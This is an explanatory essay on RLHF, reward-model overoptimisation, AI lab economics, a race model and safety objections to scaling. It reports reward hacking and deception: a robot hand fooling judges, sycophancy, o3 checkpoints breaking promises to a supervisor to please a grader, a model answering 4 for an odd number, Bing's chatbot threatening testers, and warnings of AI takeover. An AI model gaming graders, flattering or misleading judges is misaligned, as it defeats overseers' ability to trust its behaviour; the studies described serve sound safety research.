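$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more often but try fewer kinds of solution.

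*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model on school mathematics. The base model's most likely answer was wrong on 29 problems that the trained model got right, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. A separate experiment with longer training gave a somewhat different result, with accuracy rising from 30% to 41% in the 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, even when the scoring ignored formatting.

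The base model's pass@k score includes lucky guesses. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right, 256 guesses will include a correct one 92% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Scored this way, the trained models did better than the base models for every number of attempts.

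A model also can't learn by trial and error from a problem it never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 16 attempts give it less than a 2% chance of learning anything from it. Training on somewhat easier problems first may raise that chance enough for the model to learn from the hard one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, reaches the compatible conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills a model already has, but may produce new ones near the limit of its abilities.

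The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. A base model that would solve a hard problem on its sixtieth attempt is no help to someone who can't check the answers. Small gains in reliability also add up over long tasks. By any measure a user would care about, reinforcement learning on checkable answers has added problem-solving ability, while RLHF added only a little. Most published experiments on the limits of training on checkable answers used small models and modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence about the long runs behind today's best models.

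### Too much optimisation

RLHF trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, which only approximates what people want. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that as they optimised harder against an early reward model, people at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people considered worse.

Measuring this carefully would have required a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and measured how the true reward changed.

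Let KL be the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and let d be the square root of KL. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the drift penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

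$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The true reward returns to its starting value when d = e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The following figures use made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4, to show the shape of the curve.

| KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | −1.7 |

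Meanwhile, the smaller reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress down the table.

Part of the cause is ordinary statistical noise. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error, then choosing high-scoring answers also means choosing answers whose errors happen to raise the score. When the true reward and the error vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. But such noise would only slow the rise in true reward, and Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. The reward model must therefore also make worse errors on some answers than on others, most likely on answers unlike those it was trained on.

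Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't give a better true reward for the same amount of drift. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits them.

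In the experiment, a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and the curves were regular enough to predict. A developer can therefore stop training near the point where the true reward peaks, provided that somebody can still measure it.

### What human judges miss

Gao and colleagues could always measure the true reward because they had defined it as the output of a model. Human judgements, by contrast, may be wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated problems that better practice could solve, such as careless or unrepresentative labellers, from fundamental ones that no version of RLHF could fully solve. The fundamental problems include judges who can't evaluate hard tasks and judges whom a model can mislead.

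In one of their examples, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only a flat image, and the robot learned to move its hand into their line of sight, where it seemed to be reaching the object. Human judgment of text has the same weakness. In another study they cite, people checking summaries written by a model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A model that writes better will also write more convincing mistakes, and RLHF rewards it for any mistake the judge doesn't notice.

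Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a milder form of the same problem. RLHF can turn labellers' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model. Suppose that 60% of the time, labellers choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't. An accurate reward model will score the agreeable answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. With β at 0.1, fully optimising the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that had agreed half the time would then agree 98% of the time.

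Real models don't reach this extreme, and RLHF is not the only cause of flattery. Casper and colleagues noted that base models also flatter people, that larger models can do it more, and that nobody knew how much RLHF added. They thought better practice, such as using better judges, could reduce it.

OpenAI expected judges to need help with hard tasks. Stiennon and colleagues had already suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate answers quickly and accurately, and Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for such methods. In this reply, OpenAI accepted most of the criticism and treated RLHF as something to build on, while Casper and colleagues worried that developers were relying on it as the main way to make deployed models safe.

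### Models that side with their grader

Training on checkable answers removes the human judge, but the model still has an incentive to satisfy whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. The run was not RLHF, but the same concern is stronger here because a model that knows it is being graded can reason about what the grader will reward.

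When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model gives the same answer whether it aims to do the task well or to get a good grade, so good behaviour alone can't reveal its motive. To tell the two motives apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

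| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. The average over 14 coding tests on harmless matters of programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend. When the documents contrasted users' preferences with those of OpenAI's leadership and did not mention the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during the run, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simpler case. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded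 even ones, a late version of the model answered 4.

These were unfinished versions of a single model, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The documents themselves also changed behaviour. In the early version, both sets made the model break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But the gap between the two copies is hard to explain unless the model was somewhat sensitive to the grader. The method also gave the expected result on models that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. In one of these, an altered version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

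More feedback of the same kind may not fix this. If a developer penalises a broken promise, the model might learn to value honesty, or it might learn only that this grader checks for it. It would behave the same way during training in both cases. The difference would appear when the model believed nobody was grading it, or that the grader wanted something else.

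## ChatGPT, revenue and the race between laboratories

Premise 5 also includes the economic claim that products attract users, users bring in revenue and investors, and that money pays for the next training run. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), calls this loop a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. From 2020 to 2023, laboratories did gain users and investors, but investors paid for nearly all of the growth in training. Revenue caught up later at some laboratories, but not all.

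### From a programming interface to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched its first commercial product on 11 June 2020, two weeks after it published GPT-3. Fifteen months earlier, it had planned to develop technology but no products. The product was an application programming interface (API) that let developers send text to the model over the internet and get a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: sales would help pay for its research, few companies could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it.

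That September, OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using the API, and OpenAI reported that they generated 4.5 billion words a day. That is about 6 billion tokens, each requiring roughly two operations per parameter. If the full-size GPT-3 had produced them all, it would have used as much compute every five months as its training run did. Many customers probably used smaller versions, but even a modest product was already competing with research for chips.

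Codex, a version of GPT trained on public code, came next. *OpenAI*, a history of the company by Harrison, Luo and colleagues, notes that Codex is the model behind GitHub Copilot. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Microsoft's GitHub previewed it in June 2021 and began charging $10 a month a year later.

OpenAI's revenue before 2023 did not come close to paying for a frontier model. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, while the research firm Sacra estimates OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022. The 2022 estimate may be too high, because Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect $200 million in 2023.

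OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model tuned with RLHF, on a web page as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

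OpenAI didn't have enough computers for ChatGPT's users. In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Sam Altman to ask when the paid version would start. Altman replied that the only real reason to rush was that "we are just so out of capacity", according to court exhibits described in Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth*. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February. By the end of the year its annualised revenue was $2 billion, ten times what it had reportedly forecast for the whole of 2023. ChatGPT clearly beat the company's expectations, though this comparison overstates the margin a little, because a growing company earns less over a year than its latest month implies.

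### Who paid for the next training run

Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put the amount at $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that an undisclosed part of Microsoft's money took the form of credits for its cloud service, Azure, in exchange for first access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could spend the credits only on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft was both paying for training runs and supplying the machines.

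A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported. He also said that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams.

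Friar's figures for OpenAI show computing capacity and revenue growing together. The last column divides one by the other.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The numbers are consistent with that, but also with customer growth increasing the need for compute, because a company with three times as many customers needs about three times as many chips to serve them. The numbers are even weaker evidence about training, because they don't separate the chips used to train models from those used to answer customers' questions.

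Amazon's New Carlisle site allows a rough check on whether AI revenue can pay for the computing power behind it. The site costs about $32 billion per gigawatt, or $6.4 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, before electricity, salaries and interest. Annual revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt would cover that but leave little to buy a computer three times larger the following year. OpenAI's spending still exceeded its income in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*.

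Anthropic was at an earlier stage of the same loop in 2023. In April, TechCrunch published details of a pitch to investors in which the company aimed to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It wanted to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic expected this to cost $1 billion over 18 months and to take about 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders now think GPT-4, released a month before the article, had already used twice that. Anthropic also argued in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

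For some time afterwards, customers' payments didn't cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was minus 94%, The Decoder reported, so the company spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, according to the stock-market filing cited in Sacra's *Anthropic*, and spent nearly $10 billion on computing. Premise 5 therefore held for Anthropic in the end, but only because investors had first covered years of losses.

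Investors still provide much of the money for growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as playing catch-up despite its early lead. This is some evidence against the pitch's claim that leaders would be unbeatable, though that claim was about the years after 2026.

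### Google's response

Google had invented the Transformer and had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but hadn't opened LaMDA to the general public. On 10 January 2023, before Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was official, Carpenter (2023) presented it as a threat to Google in *Microsoft’s potential $10 billion investment in OpenAI should put Google on notice*.

Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft showed a version of its search engine Bing that used an OpenAI model. Google's advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. When the press noticed, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released Gemini.

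### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition could make AI developers less careful. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

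A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, but e also measures the prize for finishing first. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1, don't know which of them is abler and both are fully cautious, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their caution until they reach 0.5. A team that then went down to 0.4 would have an expected payoff of 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is now half what it would have been if both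 had stayed fully cautious, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The general result comes from the same balance. Lowering caution by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es. But the team also takes an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},\qquad P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

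If μ is at least en, the teams are fully cautious. With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Small prize (e = 0.5) | Large prize (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

How close the contest is matters once the teams know each other's abilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses caution s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own caution to just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops trying when the two are equal, so the leader can afford

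$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a caution of 0.4, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's abilities. In their two-team example, making everyone's ability public raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it has a close rival takes large risks, and the extra caution of teams with a comfortable lead doesn't offset them. Public benchmarks and product launches provide this kind of information.

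The percentages depend on setting μ to 1, so they are not forecasts. That value assumes that complete recklessness can make up for the whole difference between the most capable possible team and the least capable. If ability matters more than recklessness, μ is larger and the danger is smaller.

### How well the model fits 2020 to 2023

The formula for a leader's caution fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2020 fairly well. GPT-3 had no close rival, so OpenAI could move slowly. It opened the API as a private beta, reviewed every application before it could go live, and asked developers who their users were and how they would deal with misuse.

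The contest was much closer in February 2023, and companies took more risks. Within days of its launch, Bing's chatbot was insulting and threatening some testers, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Google rushed its announcement of Bard. Competition may also have weakened checks inside OpenAI. According to The Next Web, former director Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India without review by the company's safety board.

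Other decisions fit the idea of a race less well. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, citing possible misuse. It had GPT-4 by August 2022 but spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023. Its report on the model listed racing between developers as a risk. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to reduce that risk, and they suggested delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it less, but OpenAI kept to its planned schedule.

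Anthropic gave up more. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began offering it to customers only after publicly available models had come closer to matching it. Teams in the model never give away a lead, but a company with e near zero might, and Anthropic's decision to wait looks like an attempt not to speed up the race.

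Part of the mismatch comes from the model's assumption that caution only slows a laboratory down. RLHF made models less likely to produce offensive answers and also easier to sell, so for a while the same work often improved both safety and the product. Carelessness could also lose money, as it did for Google's shareholders. And because the race had no finishing line in 2023, a laboratory that came second could still find customers, raise money and try again, so the prize for any single release was smaller than it is in the model.

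None of this is very reassuring about later races. A bad release in 2023 embarrassed a company, which could fix it the following week. The period offers little evidence about what laboratories do when being cautious means giving up a decisive lead.

### Whether RLHF research sped up the race

If reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made ChatGPT possible, the safety researchers who developed it may have helped start the race between laboratories. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021. In January 2023 he argued that the work had done more good than harm. He thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because training on good demonstrations worked nearly as well and simpler tricks could fix many obvious faults. He also argued that companies would have developed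 it anyway as it became more valuable.

He added that holding it back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what language models could do and investment then arrived more suddenly. Researchers also needed a working version of RLHF to study how it fails and to build better methods on it.

In the main reply, a commenter said they thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved since 2020, and that ChatGPT spread because it was free, easy to reach and trained for conversation, when the public had no idea how good these models were.

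| Question | Christiano | The commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Would demonstrations alone have produced a similar success? | Yes, very nearly | No, RLHF gave much finer control over bad answers |
| Would others have developed RLHF soon? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful; the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with RLHF was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

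Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about investment than their first exchange suggested. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5%, to that broad total. Another reader thought the total was far too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a much larger increase. The commenter still expected a larger effect on timing, partly because more of this money would go directly toward human-level AI, and guessed that it would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI spending.

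Later evidence is mixed on whether demonstrations would have been enough. In May 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without any reinforcement learning. People found its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65% of comparisons. That supports Christiano on average quality, but a company also has to worry about its model's worst answers when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. The commenter cited Bing's chatbot, which by one guess Microsoft had trained on demonstrations alone, as proof that demonstrations weren't good enough for a commercial product. Others blamed the chatbot's problems on poor training data. Developers still use human preferences in the final stages of training, which suggests that preferences provide something demonstrations don't.

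It is harder to say who else would have developed RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with it, two months before ChatGPT, so OpenAI and Anthropic weren't the only laboratories using the method. But DeepMind hadn't arrived at it independently, because Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had earlier started OpenAI's work on tuning language models with human feedback. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2, released in July 2023, which shows how quickly a large company could adopt the method after seeing it work, but not how soon Meta would have developed it on its own.

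The court records have changed the argument about investment the most. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Nadella wrote to colleagues that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Microsoft was already preparing to invest another $10 billion by then. If so, the investment was not a reaction to ChatGPT. Microsoft might still have been reacting to RLHF, since OpenAI had put InstructGPT into its API that January. The records also don't explain Google's scramble in early 2023 or why OpenAI's revenue was ten times what had been expected, both of which followed ChatGPT.

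Nobody can directly measure by how many weeks ChatGPT accelerated AI development, but the largest training runs offer an indirect test, because GPT-4 finished its main training before ChatGPT existed. The compute used in the largest known runs grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. ChatGPT brought in a great deal of money without visibly speeding up that growth, which supports Christiano's smaller estimate. Growth might have slowed without ChatGPT, though, because the next runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, far more than software developers had ever paid for generated text.

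## Safety objections to scaling first, and the replies

Scaling first could be a mistake even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, because the resulting models could be dangerous. Most people who objected on these grounds took scaling laws very seriously, since they saw the danger as coming from scaling that worked. The laboratories answered these objections, but since the summer of 2026 some of the people who gave those answers have moved a long way toward their critics' position, largely because AI systems have begun to do much of the work of AI research.

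### Capability grows faster than understanding

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| More compute reliably makes models more capable. | Supporters of scaling agree. |
| More compute doesn't reliably help anyone understand or control them. | It helps indirectly, because large models have problems that researchers can't study in small ones. |
| The danger depends on the gap between what models can do and what developers understand. | Early models are too weak to do great harm, so a gap is tolerable for a while. |
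| Scaling first therefore makes AI more dangerous. | It doesn't if safety research speeds up along with the models. |

OpenAI replied to safety objections in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than people. The company wrote that discussing safety and capability separately was a false dichotomy, and that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

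Earlier experiments support the reply. Researchers with only small models would probably have missed that Anthropic's alignment tax shrank as its models got larger, and that o3 became more sensitive to its grader late in training.

But even if safety research needs a large model, it may not need a larger one every year. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 and then spent several years studying it. The two sides disagree about whether safety researchers gain more from a more capable model or from more time with the current one. OpenAI's condition doesn't settle this, because there is no agreed measure of safety progress.

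Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

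The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because, if researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, a safety-focused company gained little at the time from being able to train them. Anthropic could answer that building a frontier laboratory takes years, so it had to start before the models became interesting. Amodei now accepts much of the objection. He writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must slow down so that prevention can keep up.

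His main reason is that AI has been helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. People still set the priorities, according to Fortune (2026), and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

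Agents could also speed up safety research. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to use AI first to help people evaluate complex models and later to find new ideas for alignment. An agent that can do this can usually also help make the next model more capable, and competition pushes a laboratory toward that use. The plan therefore depends on how a company divides its agents between safety and capability work, which outsiders have mostly been unable to see.

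### Whether good behaviour shows that a model is safe

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| RLHF teaches a model to give answers that people approve of. | This removes many real faults as well as making the model useful. |
| A safe model and one that only seems safe can earn the same approval. | RLHF was a basic step, and researchers planned to give the human judges better tools. |
| Developers release models that seem safe, so RLHF encourages them to release unsafe ones. | Early release reveals faults while the stakes are low. |

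*Planning for AGI and beyond* contains evidence for both the objections and the replies. OpenAI described the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of creating "increasingly aligned and steerable models". Critics worried about inferring alignment in this way, since labellers had judged only the models' answers. But the company also wrote that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques, and tests to show when the current ones were failing.

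Developers did later build such tools. One of the most important is the chain-of-thought monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's Pachocki now expects the main ways of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to detect more often that they are being tested or trained. So OpenAI kept its promise to move beyond RLHF, but it doesn't expect the results to last without further advances.

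Christiano is more worried. In November 2026 he told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning is consistent with his 2023 defence of RLHF as something researchers needed to study, but it means that one of the method's main inventors doesn't think better methods have arrived in time.

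The argument for early release has a better record. Bing's chatbot threatened its testers in 2023, when it had little ability to do anything more harmful, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. However, public use is much less likely to reveal a model that behaves well because it predicts that its behavior will be graded. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that the harms of continuous release could come to outweigh the benefits, for example if releases sped up an unsafe race.

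### Whether an early start prevents a jump

OpenAI's best-known safety argument for scaling early appeared in a footnote to the same essay. The company distinguished between AGI arriving soon or late, and between a slow or a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period between the first AGI and much more powerful systems. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and the takeoff to be slow.

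1. Computing power gets cheaper and more plentiful even if nobody trains large models.
2. If developers wait, unused computing power accumulates. This is an overhang.
3. When somebody finally uses it, capability jumps, and society has little time to react.
4. If developers train large models early, they use up spare computing power as it appears, and capability rises gradually.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose nobody trains a frontier model for p years, while the available computing power grows h-fold a year. The first run after the pause can then be h^p times larger than the last one before it. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the jump makes up for part of the lost time:

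$$\text{time made up}=p\,\frac{\ln h}{\ln 4}$$

For a two-year pause, this gives the following results.

| Growth in available computing power | Size of the jump | Time made up | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year (Moore's law) | 2-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2.4-fold a year (recent growth in the stock of Nvidia chips) | 5.8-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold a year | 16-fold | 24 months | none |

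The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which could also accumulate during a pause. Even so, an overhang cancels a pause completely only if available computing power keeps growing as fast as the computing power used in training runs grew before the pause. A smaller overhang still makes the transition more abrupt, which was OpenAI's concern.

Step 1 was reasonable in 2018, when AI training took a tiny share of the world's spending on hardware. It is much less reasonable now that AI developers cause much of the growth in that spending. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Someone mainly worried about an overhang would not have tried to increase the supply of chips.

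OpenAI could reply that these chips don't create an overhang, because an overhang consists of unused computing power and companies put new chips to work as soon as they can. But most chips can be switched to other work, so a large supply can still make a fast takeoff possible even when the chips are all in use. If AI became good enough at research, a data centre now used to answer customers' questions could run thousands of automated researchers instead.

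The transition was fairly gradual at first, and the public had years to get used to weak models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single dramatic moment and instead saw a continuous process it could learn from.

Since early 2026, however, pretraining at OpenAI has sped up sharply. If the cause was a backlog of unused research and computing power, as gw suggested, then OpenAI built up its own overhang while following the scaling-first strategy. The early start gave society useful experience, but it hasn't prevented a sudden acceleration and has left less time to prepare for one.

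### Why a careful laboratory would join the race

Premise 6 is that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than away from it. Anthropic set out the reasoning in March 2023 in *Core views on AI safety*. It planned for three possibilities, without claiming to know how hard safety would be. If existing methods such as RLHF were nearly sufficient, the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. If safety was difficult but achievable, Anthropic's research might determine whether it was achieved. If safety was impossible in practice, the company's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world to stop.

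Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models in all of these cases, because some safety methods, such as having models criticise one another's answers, work only when the models are capable enough, and some dangers might appear only near human level. The company acknowledged that its work could speed up AI, and that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. To limit the harm, it generally avoided publishing research that would make models more capable.

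Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found this unpersuasive because it hardly discusses incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, he wrote, so a claim that they would resist needs a long defence. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The model of a race between equally competitive teams partly supports his objection, since adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80% when the prize is large. A newcomer that is more careful than the rest could still reduce the danger, but only if it stays careful and doesn't frighten its rivals into taking more risks.

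In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks a careful company influences its competitors. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it also works through customers and the press.

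This account comes from an interested party, though some practices did spread. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy linking further scaling to safety tests. OpenAI published its own version within three months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei concedes the critics' main point when he writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

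Some of Anthropic's early supporters had not expected it to lead the field. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, the company's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The post concludes that prospective employees should treat Anthropic more like an ordinary frontier laboratory. Anthropic did show restraint in 2022, when it held back the first Claude, but that restraint ended once it had large investors and a product to sell, as Matuschak's objection would predict.

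In his October 2026 essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives safety-minded researchers the opposite of Anthropic's advice. One reason to stay is that outsiders have rarely been able to study unreleased models or how companies train them. That reason would be weaker if laboratories gave independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. Researchers could then study frontier models without helping to build them.

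### The call for a six-month pause

*Planning for AGI and beyond* left room for a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important for outsiders to review plans before training began, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the essay to a fine statement on climate change that ExxonMobil might release, promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat.

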